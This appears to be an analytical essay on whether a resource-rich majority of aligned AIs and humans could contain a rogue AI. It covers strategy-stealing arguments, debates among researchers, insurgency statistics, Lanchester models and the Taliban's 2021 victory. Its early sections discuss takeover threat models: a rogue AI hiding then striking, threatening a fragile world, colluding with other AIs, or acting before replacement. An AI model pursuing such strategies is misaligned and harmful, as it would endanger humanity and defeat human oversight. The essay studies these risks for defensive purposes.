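# When small rogue actors defeat resource-rich majorities, and what this means for defense against rogue AI

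## The claim that a well-resourced majority of AIs can contain a rogue minority

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now run in very large numbers, and many act for hours without a person checking each step. Safety researchers call a system aligned if it acts as its legitimate overseers intend, and misaligned if it pursues aims those overseers would reject. Nobody has a method that guarantees alignment, so a world with many AI systems will probably contain some misaligned ones. The outcome then depends on the aligned systems and the people, companies and governments behind them, who would presumably start with nearly all of the computers, money and weapons.

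A common view is that a rogue minority of AIs would lose to everyone else, mainly because the majority would be so much larger. Researchers on AI safety forums worked out a mathematical version of this view in the 2010s, and a simpler version, that good AI will stop bad AI, is familiar from public debates. If the view is right, humanity can survive a few alignment failures, but if it is wrong, a single failure might be catastrophic. Small groups have hurt, outlasted and occasionally overthrown opponents many times richer, which is some reason to doubt the view, though a great many other small groups lost and were forgotten as a result.

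### What it means for a small actor to win

A rogue actor is a person, group or AI system that pursues aims the majority would stop if it could. In a June 2023 interview with Rudyard Griffiths for the Canadian outlet The Hub, the physicist Max Tegmark described three ways AI might wipe people out. In the first, which he calls rogue AI, an AI relentlessly pursues a goal that conflicts with human ones. In the second, someone who wants to kill people commands an obedient AI to do it. In the third, firms and armies that hand their decisions to machines outcompete those that refuse, until people control nothing. The AI in the first case and the person in the second are both rogue actors. The third case involves no rogue actor because the majority takes part willingly, so containing a minority would not prevent it.

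Containment means keeping a rogue actor from causing catastrophic damage or gaining decisive power, even if the actor continues to exist. Most rich countries contain organized crime in roughly this sense, though none has abolished it.

Arguments about containment often conflate three senses in which a small actor can win: it does great harm (damage), it outlasts an opponent that wants it gone (survival), or it ends up in charge (takeover). A gang that poisons a city's water and is jailed within days, for example, succeeds only in the first sense. In most human conflicts, the side that loses a single attack survives and can respond, so damage rarely decides the outcome. This is less clear with AI, since an engineered pandemic could be as final as any takeover.

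A side's share of resources, such as money, computing power, people and weapons, predicts less than one might expect about whether a majority can contain a rogue minority. Suppose a majority has 99 units of strength spread evenly across 100 sites, and a rogue actor has 1 unit. Each site is guarded by 0.99 units, so the rogue actor is stronger than the guards at any single site it attacks with everything it has. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an essay on whether aligned AI could stop a hostile one, calls this the "many-to-one" problem, in which a defender has to secure many weak points against an attacker who needs only one success.

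How bad the problem is depends on the offense-defense balance, which is the amount a defender must spend to offset each dollar spent on attack. A 99-to-1 resource advantage is ample if that amount is two dollars, but insufficient if it is two hundred.

The guards can also move. Once the majority knows which site is under attack, it can send the other 98 units there, and the attacker loses. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the detection lag, which is the time between the start of a hostile action and the moment the defender recognizes it. It also depends on how fast the guards can agree to move. Coordination cost is what a majority loses in time, effort and effectiveness because its members must agree and act together. Lost effort hardly matters at these ratios, since a majority that wastes half its strength on internal argument still outweighs a 1 percent minority by almost fifty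 to one, but lost time can matter enormously if the attack finishes before the majority responds. The attacker also usually chooses when to strike, which gives it a first-mover advantage, the gain from acting before the opponent is ready, including from choosing the time and place.

### The strategy-stealing argument

The best-known formal case for optimism is Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, imagined a world in which misaligned AI controls 1 percent of resources and humans, helped by aligned AI, control 99 percent. The humans split into 99 groups with 1 percent each, and every group copies whatever the misaligned AI does to gain influence. All hundred players then have equal resources and the same plan, so there is no reason for any of them to do better than another. Each can expect to end up with 1 percent of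 the influence over the future, which leaves the humans with 99 percent.

The argument depends on the premise that gives the post its name. Christiano supposes that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a human group of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of "flexible influence". The influence must be flexible because people do not yet know what they want in the long run. They need influence they can use later, such as money or computing power, whereas an AI with one fixed goal could start spending its resources at once.

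The phrase "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory, where a player cannot have a winning strategy if her opponent could always adopt it. Both there and in the AI case, the premise is about which strategies are available, so nobody has to copy one. A majority that found a better plan than the rogue's would use it.

A second claim, often confused with the copying argument, is that the majority could coordinate to shut down any misaligned system and end up with more than 99 percent. Most people mean this when they talk about good AI defeating bad AI, but it demands more of the majority. Under the copying argument, the 99 groups can ignore one another, and the rogue survives and keeps its 1 percent forever. That counts as containment only if nobody can do catastrophic damage with 1 percent. To stop the rogue, the majority must find it, agree about it and get to it in time.

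### The theorem behind it

Jessica Taylor proved the symmetry step in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*, for a game with n players. Each player picks an action, and player i receives a share s_i(x, a_1, …, a_n), where x is a fact about the world that the players may not know. Shares are never negative and always add up to 1. The game is symmetric, meaning that players who trade places also trade shares and nothing else changes. A coalition is a set of players with a joint policy, which is a probability distribution over their combined actions.

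Taylor's theorem concerns a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number greater than 1. Given the other players' policies, the coalition has a policy that yields at least (k − 1)/k of the shares in expectation, whatever x turns out to be.

An example with 1,000 players, 10 of them rogue, so that k is 100, illustrates the proof. The other 990 divide into 99 groups of 10. Each group draws its joint action from the same distribution the rogues use, independently of the other groups. By symmetry, all 100 groups, including the rogues, have the same expected share. The shares add up to 1, so the rogues expect one hundredth and the majority expects the other 99 hundredths.

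This proof requires players to coordinate only within their own group of 10, which the rogues must do too. The 990 never act as a single body, so the majority does not need to be better organized than the minority. This helps the majority, because large coalitions are usually worse organized. Taylor contrasted this with a game where a majority takes nearly everything by secretly agreeing on a random action that outsiders can only guess at. She doubted the majority could keep this secret, since a small coalition can spy on a large one more easily than the reverse.

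The guarantee is also tight. A commenter pointed out games in which a coalition just short of two-thirds of the players can get no more than half the value. A 99 percent majority is guaranteed a share only slightly smaller than its size, but the theorem does not show that majorities can overpower minorities. Taylor agreed that it delivers a share in proportion to size, and called that unsurprising.

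The result assumes that the shares always add up to 1, so no player can destroy part of the total, and damage, in the sense above, cannot happen. The result also concerns expected shares. If the contest is winner-take-all, an expected 99 percent for the majority means a one-in-a-hundred chance that the rogue takes everything. Ten such contests in a row, with ten different rogues, would give nearly a one-in-ten chance of losing the world at some point. That would be an acceptable bet with money, but it seems like a poor one with the future of humanity, and "contain" does not describe it very well.

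The phrase "given the policies of everyone else" also implies that the majority must know what the rogues are doing before it can do the same. Taylor named a related difficulty. In the real world, the right way to gather resources depends on an agent's circumstances, so an action in the model has to mean something like a way of turning those circumstances into a plan. She left open the problem of how to interpret another agent's behavior in those terms well enough to copy it.

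### Where conflict breaks the symmetry

Christiano listed eleven ways the premise could fail. The most basic is that alignment might prove too hard, in which case misaligned AIs would reason very well in pursuit of their own goals and humans would have no equally capable AIs they could trust. Five others directly concern conflict, and each describes a strategy that works for a rogue AI but fails for anyone who copies it.

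The most serious asymmetry is that humans are fragile. People need food, clean air and a narrow range of temperatures, while software needs electricity and cooling, so a misaligned AI could start a pandemic or a famine and survive it. The majority could not respond in kind, because a pathogen it released would kill people on its own side. The theorem assumes that if the players swapped positions, their payoffs would swap too, and here they would not. But until robots can run the power stations and repair the data centers, an AI that killed the people who do this work would soon stop running.

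If the world is fragile, a rogue actor can bargain by threatening to wreck it. An actor that does not much mind carrying out the threat can demand far more than its 1 percent share, and a majority that values the world cannot credibly make the same threat in return. The obvious defense is a firm policy of never giving in to threats, which removes the reason to make them. But the majority and each of its members would have to keep to that policy while under threat, and any member might prefer a private deal.

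It is harder to say which side recklessness favors. A rogue AI may accept risks of total ruin that no responsible government would, especially if its developers are about to replace it and it has little to lose. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who argues that a model that expects replacement within months may have to act as soon as it has any chance of success. This partly helps the majority, because reckless attackers strike while they are weak and mostly fail, and defenders learn from each failure. A patient rogue that waited until it was sure of success would be much more dangerous. The same essay describes both kinds. In one scenario an AI spends a long period making itself indispensable, and in another it lashes out from inside the laboratory.

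AIs may also unite more easily than people do, since many copies of one model might share an aim and trust one another while humans quarrel. Taylor's proof partly covers this, because it only requires each aligned group to be as cohesive as the rogues at the same size. If the aligned groups are less cohesive than that, the symmetry between them and the rogues no longer holds. Skeptics of AI collusion answer that trust between machines also takes work to establish, and that overseers might use any channel through which misaligned AIs recognize and reassure each other. For example, if the AIs conspire by email, a human can pose as one of them and ask about the plan.

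Finally, people spend most of their resources on other goals, such as housing, medicine, holidays and their children, while a single-minded AI can invest everything in gaining power. Suppose the majority puts 5 percent of its 99 units into the contest. The ratio drops from 99 to 1 to about 5 to 1, and the rogue's share of the resources in play rises from 1 percent to about 17 percent. Christiano judged that this gives misaligned AI a one-time advantage but leaves the basic dynamics of strategy-stealing unchanged. Wei Dai, a veteran writer on these questions who debated the post with him, found that too glib. He argued that if people would, on reflection, care much more about the long run than they do now, a one-time loss could still deprive them of much of the future's value.

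Dai also objected to the word "assumption", because strategy-stealing looked more like a goal, something people would work to make possible and then rely on. That goal is sensible only if it is achievable and if success would give people most of what they want. Otherwise it would make more sense to get far enough ahead to prevent misaligned AI from arising, or to have governments agree to prevent it. Christiano replied that he had meant a premise for use in other arguments, and that he would welcome a better name for the research goal. He also added a failure that he thought probably belonged in the post. People may hand their resources to a misaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time, which would shrink the 99 percent without any conflict.

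Dai worried most that an AI that defers to its users would respect their mistakes, including the common one of failing to understand a subtle strategy, let alone adopt it. A rogue AI would not have this limitation. Christiano replied that the user's instruction would be closer to "get me influence I can use later, and keep me in control of it" than to "start a car company", and the AI could use everything it knew to carry it out. Dai thought this reply used a narrow idea of human preferences to argue that the AI was safe and a broad one to argue that it was competitive. They did not settle the disagreement, which matters because if deference makes an AI much less effective, it would be weaker than a rogue with the same resources.

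### The opponent nobody has noticed

Some readers raised a blunter objection to the 99-to-1 story. They argued that a rogue AI with 1 percent of the world's resources would hide rather than compete economically, and then, when ready, try to kill or disable nearly everyone in a single blow. The majority could easily crush the rogue with overwhelming force if it knew the rogue existed.

Defenders of the argument replied that Christiano's list already covers the ingredients of such an attack, and that the premise holds only that an equally good strategy exists, not that copying is the best one. Both points are correct, but neither helps much with what seems to be the largest gap between the model and the world, which is that the majority may not know the rogue is there. The theorem takes the rogues' policy as an input, and people who don't know they are in a contest can't use a strategy that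 would have worked. Taylor's remark about spying makes the problem worse, because the rogue probably knows a good deal about the majority's plans.

### "More numerous and well-funded"

The popular case for containment is informal. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, put it most plainly to Griffiths in June 2023, just before a public debate in Toronto on whether AI poses an existential threat. Asked about bad actors with powerful AI, he answered that societies have had countermeasures against such people for as long as there has been technology. If bad actors get powerful AI, he said, the good people, "considerably more numerous and well-funded, will have more powerful AI." As an example of AI being the solution, he pointed to social media, where companies already relied heavily on it to take down terrorist propaganda and hate speech.

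This argument is about human criminals with AI tools. When Griffiths pressed him on machines that might turn on people by themselves, LeCun gave three different arguments. First, engineers will build AI step by step, starting with systems much less intelligent than people, which run in a sandbox and have an off switch. Second, the wish to dominate comes from a particular evolutionary history, which humans share with baboons and chimpanzees but not with orangutans, and engineers need not put it into a machine. Third, if it turned out that nobody could make such systems safe, nobody would build them. These are reasons to think rogue AIs will be rare, which would make them easier to contain, but they don't show that a majority could beat one that did appear.

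Two further arguments strengthen his case. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* lists advantages that a defender working in the open has over a fugitive: money, manpower, communication channels, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. Having to obey the law is a handicap for the defender, but it also gives the defender access to most of the world. Selfish AIs might also side with the majority. An AI that owns property has reason to fear a world in which the strong take what they like, because a stronger AI may come along later. On this view, a rogue would face humans and their loyal AIs, as well as many selfish AIs that prefer order.

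The same essay expresses this hope conditionally, which makes it easier to defend than LeCun's version. If defensive AI can decisively shift the balance toward defense in the areas that matter, the world may depend less on hard-to-reach agreements such as a pause in development. LeCun spoke as though greater numbers would produce that shift by themselves. Content moderation is weak evidence that they would. Moderators can miss a large share of what they look for, because one surviving propaganda video is not a catastrophe, and they can learn from a steady stream of attempts. A defender against a first strike may be unable to tolerate misses and may have no earlier attempts to learn from.

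### Objections from Byrnes and Bengio

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who wrote a long response to the Toronto debate, disputed the premise that good AI will be available. LeCun's plan needs powerful machines that reliably do what good people want. If nobody has solved alignment, such machines may not exist, and then it doesn't matter how many good people there are or how much they have spent. Byrnes thought this was his main disagreement with LeCun. LeCun believes he knows roughly how to build a subservient AI of human-level ability, while Byrnes expects that design to produce a callous one.

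LeCun's own remarks to Griffiths partly support Byrnes. He said he had a potential solution, that his team had not built it, and that "we don't know if it works." He also called the language models of the day intrinsically unsafe and bet that more controllable designs would replace them within five years. The deadline for that bet is 2028, but the leading AI agents of 2026 are still language models. By LeCun's standard, then, the good side has so far relied on unsafe systems. He would presumably reply that such systems will never become capable enough to threaten anyone, but that reply looks weaker than it did in 2023.

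Byrnes also rejected the mathematical version of the argument. He granted that the conclusion follows from the premises, at 99 to 1 or any other ratio, but he disputed the premises. He argued that misaligned AIs can use wars, pandemics and food shortages against humans much more than humans can use them against AIs. The aligned side will bicker, and laws, customs and taboos will slow it down. Its AIs may also be less capable because, for safety, they act cautiously and wait for human approval. Byrnes noted that Christiano's post already made all these points, but he disagreed with its conclusion. He would have concluded that the assumption is more or less false and not worth anyone's time.

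Christiano and Byrnes disagree partly about emphasis. Christiano meant his list of failures as a work plan, and it is useful for deciding what to fix. Byrnes's view is the better guide to whether we should feel safe, because an argument with eleven known holes offers little comfort until somebody fills them. The effectiveness lost by making AI systems safe is at least measurable in principle. If aligned systems were half as effective as misaligned ones, a 99-to-1 lead in resources would still be a lead of about 50 to 1 in strength. The loss becomes dangerous when it is combined with surprise and fragility.

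About a year after debating LeCun in Toronto, Yoshua Bengio published *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. In it, he responded to the argument that if everyone had their own human-level AI, the good AIs would win because there are more good people. He first pointed out that an owner's goodwill does not guarantee that the AI will behave well. Even if most AIs did behave well, he wrote, it is "not at all sure" that they would defeat a rogue minority, because the outcome depends on the offense-defense balance and the rogues will naturally choose a weapon that favors attack.

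Bengio's example is biological weapons. An attacker can develop them secretly and release them all at once, and deaths then grow exponentially while the defenders look for a cure. Human armies have mostly avoided such weapons, and Bengio thinks the main reason is that the pathogen could infect the side that released it. Even an attacker with a cure could not rely on it, because the pathogen mutates. This risk would not deter an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity, so the long record of human restraint gives little reason to expect restraint from such an AI.

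Bengio's case is stronger than the generic claim that offense beats defense, which is often false, because it needs only one domain where offense wins by enough. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* states this as the "single domain theorem", under which the whole defense fails if the attacker can win in any one domain that suffices for takeover. The theorem is close to true by definition, but it does show why a large majority can be strong on average and still lose. The essay's table, which it labels speculative, rates biology as strongly favoring offense at present.

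Supporters of the claim can mainly reply that the balance between attack and defense in a domain can change. The essay proposes watching for new pathogens, designing vaccines quickly with AI, spreading out the factories that make them, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Screening is the most interesting of these because it could expose an attack while it is being prepared. To make a virus, an AI needs materials, equipment and probably people, and the majority owns nearly all the places where those come from, so each purchase is a chance to notice. Several imperfect layers of defense may together stop an attack that none would stop alone, as long as the attacker has to pass through all of them. Bengio agreed that the world should definitely try to find countermeasures, but he denied that anyone could count on having them in time, and nothing LeCun told Griffiths answers that objection.

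*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* concludes that the balance remains uncertain, so a world of many AIs might face an existential threat even after alignment is solved. It concedes that its threat models come from extrapolation and thought experiments, because there are no historical examples of an AI takeover. There are many examples of small actors fighting large ones, however, and they can help show whether a majority is likely to meet three conditions. First, it has to notice the attack in time. The theorem assumes that the majority knows its rival's policy, but Bengio's attacker works in silence. Second, it has to act together. Separate groups can keep their share of resources by copying the rival's policy, but stopping a rogue requires quick agreement among parties with other things to do. Third, it has to survive the first attack with enough left to use its advantage.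 Holding 99 percent of resources is a large advantage for a majority that meets all three conditions. Insurgencies, conquests, terrorist attacks and computer intrusions, including the ones that failed, give some idea of how often majorities meet them.

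## Insurgents against stronger armies, and the Taliban's victory

Insurgencies are the best-documented contests between small groups and much richer opponents. An insurgency is a long armed struggle by a non-state group against a government. The group usually fights by ambush and sabotage because it would lose an open battle. Political scientists have listed hundreds of insurgencies and other lopsided wars, including many that are largely forgotten. Their lists make it possible to estimate a base rate, or how often the weak side wins across all comparable cases.

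### How often the strong side wins

The best-known count of such wars is *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), by the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft. It covers 197 wars since 1800 that averaged at least 1,000 battle deaths a year and in which one side was much stronger than the other. Arreguín-Toft measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He halved the stronger side's figure, because great powers have commitments elsewhere, and included a war only if the result was still at least five times the weaker side's figure.

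This 5-to-1 threshold is lower than it sounds, because multiplying population by soldiers exaggerates the gap. A country with a population and an army each 3.2 times as large as its enemy's meets it. In 1965 the United States had about ten times North Vietnam's population and ten times its soldiers, or roughly 50 to 1 on this scale. A side with 99 times as much of both would score about 4,900 to 1. Many of these wars were therefore far more even than the 99-to-1 contest in Christiano's thought experiment. The measure also leaves out money and technology. By this measure, the strong side lost the Six-Day War of 1967, because Israel had fewer people and soldiers than the Arab states it defeated.

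Arreguín-Toft's 2005 book, also called *How the Weak Win Wars*, extends the count to 200 wars. The stronger side won 71.5 percent of them overall, but its success rate fell from 88.2 percent in 1800–1849 to 79.5 percent in 1850–1899, 65.1 percent in 1900–1949, and 48.8 percent in 1950–1999.

Arreguín-Toft counted stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the strong side, so his figures don't show that weak sides now beat strong ones half the time. The Korean War, for example, appears as a defeat for the stronger party. In many other cases, the weak side expelled a foreign power that remained secure at home. Algeria's rebels won independence from France but never threatened to take over France itself. Of the three senses of winning, these wars mostly show survival. Takeovers did happen, as in Cuba in 1959, but the rebels usually took over a weak local government.

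### Why strong sides began to lose more often

Arreguín-Toft's explanation distinguishes between direct and indirect strategies. A direct strategy tries to destroy the enemy's ability to fight, usually by defeating its army, while an indirect strategy tries to destroy its will to continue. A weak side's indirect strategy is guerrilla warfare, in which small bands avoid battle and make the war long and expensive. A strong side's indirect strategy is what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, as when an army kills or imprisons civilians to break a rebellion.

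When both sides use the same approach, he argued, the strong side wins quickly because nothing deflects its power. When the approaches differ, the weak side avoids that power and the war drags on. The strong side's leaders promised a quick victory, so they must escalate or look incompetent, and eventually the public or a rival elite forces them to stop. His data fit this fairly well. Strong sides won 76 percent of same-approach wars, and weak sides won 63 percent of the others. Same-approach wars lasted 2.7 years on average, and the others 4.9.

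He also used the theory to explain why strong sides began to lose more often. After the Second World War, the great powers built armies for tank battles in Europe, while rebels from Algeria to Malaya copied Mao Zedong's long guerrilla campaign in China, so mismatched wars became more common.

The growing share of mismatched wars, in which the two sides used different approaches, explains only a small part of the rise in weak-side victories. That share rose from 5.9 percent in 1800–1849 to 22.2 percent in 1950–1998. On his figures, weak sides win 24 percent of same-approach wars and 63 percent of mismatched ones. Applying those rates to each period's mix gives an expected success rate of about 26 percent for the earlier period (0.941 × 24 + 0.059 × 63) and about 33 percent for the later one (0.778 × 24 + 0.222 × 63). The actual rate rose from 12 percent to 51 percent, so the change in strategy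 accounts for 6 or 7 points of a 39-point rise.

Most of the change happened within the same-approach wars, which the theory predicts strong sides will win easily. In the appendix to his article, strong sides won 28 of the 30 same-approach wars that began in 1800–1849, but only 18 of the 30 that began in 1950 or later. Some classifications look odd. The appendix lists Vietnam, Algeria and the Soviet war in Afghanistan as same-approach wars, although all three are famous guerrilla victories and a footnote in the same article puts Vietnam in the other group. Moving all three to that group would help his theory, but strong sides would still have won only 18 of the remaining 27 same-approach wars.

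An older explanation comes from Andrew Mack, who argued in the 1975 article *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* that a weak side fights for survival while a strong side fights for something it can live without. The larger the gap in power, the less the strong side cares about winning, and the sooner its public tires of casualties. On this view, the United States left Vietnam because it had less at stake than North Vietnam did.

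Arreguín-Toft thought Mack was right about political exhaustion but wrong about its source. Strong states often persuade themselves that a distant war is vital. Britain fought two tiny Boer republics in South Africa because it believed that the sea route to India, and so the empire, depended on the Cape. American leaders came to see Vietnam as a test of their credibility everywhere. He also pointed out that if the gap in power is the same, unequal stakes cannot explain why strong sides lose more often now than in 1850. These are fair objections to Mack's claim that power determines how much a side cares, but they weigh less against the simpler idea that a side able to withdraw often will. A majority fighting for its own survival cannot withdraw, so these wars are limited evidence about containing rogue actors in general.

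In *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), Lyall and Wilson objected that Arreguín-Toft had mixed guerrilla wars with conventional wars and urban revolts, and had not controlled for other differences between the cases. They built a larger dataset of 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005, all with guerrilla tactics and at least 1,000 battle deaths. It shows an even sharper decline in government victories. Great powers won about 81 percent of these wars before the First World War and 40 percent afterward, while the rate for other states fell from 80 percent to 33 percent. Draws again count as government failures.

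Lyall and Wilson blame mechanization for much of this. Nineteenth-century armies took their food from nearby villages, often by force. This was brutal, but it brought soldiers into daily contact with local people, and the soldiers learned the language, the feuds and who might inform on whom. A modern army needs fuel and spare parts from home, lives on large bases and only drives through villages. It struggles to tell insurgents from civilians, so it punishes the wrong people and drives them toward the rebels. In Vietnam, American officials generally rated hamlets guarded by marines on foot as more politically reliable than similar ones guarded by mechanized army units, because the marines stayed in the hamlets.

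The statistics support this story, but imprecisely. Among wars after 1917, going from the least to the most mechanized armies cut the estimated chance of a government victory by half, though the margin of error for that reduction runs from 7 to 89 percent. Outside help mattered at least as much. Rebels with both foreign aid and a refuge in a neighboring country cut the government's chance by 87 percent, compared with rebels who had neither. Being a foreign occupier cut it by 59 percent. Lyall and Wilson treat that figure as a sign of nationalism, but it also fits Mack's view, since occupiers can leave. Surprisingly, mountainous terrain made no clear difference.

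Their most important result here is that states with more people, industry and soldiers were more likely to defeat insurgents in the nineteenth century but, in their main comparison of the two periods, not after the First World War. Whatever the reason, a larger share of resources no longer reliably predicted who would win these wars.

Researchers still disagree about the causes. Yuri Zhukov studied almost 200 insurgencies since 1804 and found that democracies were more likely to defeat them, while Lyall and Wilson found no advantage for democracies overall and a disadvantage after 1945. Researchers agree more on how often governments win. The Dupuy Institute's *Insurgencies, Civil Conflicts, And Messy Endings* (2017) counts government successes in about half of the insurgencies and interventions since the Second World War (42 of 83). Roughly a third of those successes did not last.

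However, all of these figures exaggerate a typical rebel's chances. The lists include a conflict only after it has killed a thousand people, so they leave out a conspiracy that the police break up in its first week. Lyall and Wilson also suspect they missed nineteenth-century groups whose enemies destroyed them completely. More accurately, a modern state fails to defeat about half of the small groups that survive long enough to fight a war.

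### Why hiding offsets numbers

A simple model shows how a side with far more soldiers can lose. In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester described battles with equations that Kress (2020), in *Lanchester Models for Irregular Warfare*, reviews along with their modern descendants. Let R be the number of regular soldiers and G the number of their opponents. If everyone can see everyone else, and each fighter disables enemies at the same rate a, then

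dR/dt = −aG and dG/dt = −aR.

Each side's losses depend only on how many enemies are shooting at it. If R and G are the sizes of the two forces, R² − G² therefore stays constant throughout the battle, and a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers. If 1,000 soldiers meet 100 equally skilled opponents in the open, the larger force wipes out the smaller one and has √(1,000² − 100²), or about 995, survivors, so it loses about five people.

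In 1962 Seymour Deitchman adapted the equations to guerrilla war in *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare*. The guerrillas can still see the soldiers, but the soldiers can only fire into the area where guerrillas might be. As the guerrillas become fewer, they become harder to hit:

dR/dt = −aG and dG/dt = −bRG.

Dividing one equation by the other shows that bR²/2 − aG stays constant. The regulars win only if bR²/2 is greater than aG at the start. Their numbers are still squared, but b may be tiny.

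The value of b depends on the size of the crowd the guerrillas hide in. Suppose the soldiers shoot as well as the guerrillas but must choose targets at random among A people who all look alike. The chance of choosing a guerrilla is G/A, so b equals a/A, and the army wins only if R²/(2A) exceeds G. With 1,000 soldiers and 100 guerrillas, the army wins if the crowd is smaller than 5,000 and loses if it is larger. In a crowd of 1,000, the army loses about 106 soldiers before winning, and in a crowd of 4,000 it loses about 553.

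A big enough majority can still overcome this disadvantage. With 9,900 soldiers against the same 100 guerrillas, a ratio of 99 to 1, the army wins unless the crowd is larger than about 490,000 people. It would therefore win easily in a village but lose in a city of a million.

The calculation also assumes that the army is willing to shoot at random into a crowd. When 100 guerrillas hide among 5,000 people, 49 of every 50 targets are innocent. Kress describes an extension in which these deaths produce recruits. If every ten innocent deaths bring the guerrillas one new member, the army can eliminate them only if it knows its target more than about one time in eleven. Below that level, no number of soldiers is enough, because each soldier creates more guerrillas than he removes. If each innocent death produces a recruit, the army needs to know its target more than half the time.

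Information therefore helps far more than numbers in such a war. An army of 1,000 that fires blindly would lose to 100 guerrillas among 10,000 people, even if the guerrillas gained no recruits. If informers let the army aim just one shot in twenty at a known guerrilla, it would win with about 93 of its soldiers dead.

Many successful campaigns against guerrillas have worked by removing their cover or support, or by gathering better information about them, often causing terrible harm. In the Caucasus, Russian troops could not catch Chechen raiders who vanished into beech forests, so they cut the forests down over three decades. In South Africa, the British separated the guerrillas from their supporters by putting Boer civilians into concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died. In Vietnam, the American Phoenix program used informers to find and kill the leaders of the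 southern guerrillas. Arreguín-Toft considers it the most successful American initiative of the war, and also a mild form of barbarism.

These equations illustrate one mechanism and leave out most of what decides a war. The Dupuy Institute (2018) reproduces an analysis of historical battles that found the ratio of forces to be a poor predictor of victory. A later paper in Deitchman's tradition, *Lanchester Models of Guerrilla Engagements*, states that such models cannot predict how an insurgency will end. Armies also usually retreat, negotiate or go home, as happened in Afghanistan, rather than fight to the last soldier.

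### The Taliban, 2001–2021

The United States attacked Afghanistan in October 2001 because its rulers, the Taliban, were sheltering al-Qaeda. By December the Taliban had lost every major city. They had tried to hold ground against Afghan rivals supported by American aircraft, and they lost as Lanchester's original equations would suggest. The war looked finished, and the publisher's description of Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2005) cites Afghanistan as a war the United States won "in a few months".

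The surviving Taliban regrouped as guerrillas. At the peak of the foreign deployment in 2011, they faced more than 130,000 foreign troops, about 100,000 of them American, and a growing Afghan army and police force. By 2021 the Afghan government claimed to have about 300,000 soldiers and police. Common estimates put the Taliban at about 60,000 full-time fighters and perhaps as many part-time ones.

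The gap in money was much wider. Congress approved $144.7 billion for rebuilding Afghanistan, according to the *Final Report* (2025) of SIGAR, the American watchdog for Afghan reconstruction. That is more than the Marshall Plan cost, adjusted for inflation. About $90.5 billion of it went to the Afghan security forces, according to Amu TV's *US watchdog says nearly $30 billion lost to waste and fraud*. American military operations cost another $763 billion, according to Aaj News' *The $144bn debacle*. Reconstruction and military operations together cost about $45 billion a year. United Nations monitors estimated in 2021 that the Taliban raised between $300 million and $1.6 billion a year from taxes, drugs, mining and donors. The ratio was therefore roughly between 30 to 1 and 150 to 1, which makes this one of the few wars that resemble the 99-to-1 case.

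The Taliban could not have lasted without a refuge in Pakistan, where their leaders lived and their fighters went to rest, train and recover from wounds. American drones attacked some militants there, but the United States would not invade a nuclear-armed partner, especially one whose roads carried much of the coalition's supplies. The Taliban therefore had both outside aid and a foreign sanctuary, the combination that Lyall and Wilson found most damaging to governments.

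The coalition also struggled to coordinate. About fifty countries sent troops, and many attached conditions, such as a ban on fighting at night or on leaving a particular province, so commanders who needed reinforcements sometimes could not use soldiers already in the country. For years, an American counterterrorism mission operated alongside a NATO stabilization mission under a separate command. Troops from one might hunt insurgents in a valley where troops from the other were trying to win over the residents. American commanders usually stayed for a year or two, and their replacements often changed the plan.

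It is hard to say how much this division hurt the war effort. The United States supplied most of the troops and nearly all of the air power, so it could have imposed a strategy if it had settled on one. The Afghanistan War Commission, which Congress created to study the war, lists coalition cohesion and Pakistan's role among its main themes. According to the commission's *Interim Report 2026* (2026), its staff had interviewed 307 people by the end of July. The commission's conclusions, which will be the closest thing to an official verdict on these questions, are due in August 2027.

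The Afghan army was also much smaller than it looked. Commanders invented soldiers, or failed to report deaths and desertions, and kept the salaries. Khalid Payenda, the last finance minister before the Taliban returned, told the BBC in November 2021 that most of the 300,000 troops and police did not exist, and that officials might have inflated the total more than sixfold. He had an interest in blaming others, and may have understated the number of real troops and police. If he was right, the government had about 50,000, slightly fewer than the Taliban's full-time fighters, whom it outnumbered five to one in the official count.

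The theft also left real soldiers without food, ammunition and pay. The Washington Examiner's *US-backed former Afghan government was ‘a white collar criminal enterprise’* reports that Gene Aloise, the acting head of SIGAR, blamed corruption for turning the population against the government and weakening the army. According to the same article, 66,000 Afghan troops and 2,450 American service members died in the war, so it would be unfair to say that Afghans would not fight.

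SIGAR's quarterly reports described more and more districts falling to the Taliban, and Aloise told reporters that "you could predict the future" from those reports, according to Defense One (2025). The American command responded to the bad figures partly by no longer assessing who controlled each district, which SIGAR disclosed in 2019. The coalition knew about its enemy from the first day, so it did not face the detection lag of a surprise attack. Its difficulty was that it could not tell which villagers were Taliban and did not act on what it did know.

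The war ended in a series of surrenders. In February 2020, after talks that excluded the Afghan government, the United States agreed with the Taliban to withdraw its troops. President Joe Biden confirmed the withdrawal in April 2021, and the contractors who maintained the Afghan air force soon left too. Isolated outposts could no longer count on food, ammunition or rescue. The Taliban, often through village elders, offered soldiers safe passage and sometimes money if they handed over their weapons. Some of these deals were made in early 2020, and far more had been made by the summer of 2021.

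Each surrender made the next one more likely. A garrison has a reason to hold out if it expects the rest of the army to fight, but if it expects the others to give up, it risks dying for a government that will be gone in a month. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in the 1970s how abruptly such a situation can tip. Suppose the most nervous of 100 garrisons surrenders without prompting, the next surrenders once one other has, the next once two others have, and so on. All 100 surrender, even though 99 of them were willing to fight if everyone else did. But if the second garrison is a little braver and waits until three others have given up, only the first one surrenders.

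The two armies in this example are almost identical, so an outside observer would have great trouble telling which was about to collapse. A similar difficulty probably explains why the forecasts about Afghanistan were so poor. The Taliban took their first provincial capital on August 6, 2021. A few days later, American intelligence officials thought Kabul might last 30 to 90 days. It fell on August 15, and in several large cities there was little or no fighting at the end. SIGAR's *Final Report* calls it a "stunningly rapid collapse".

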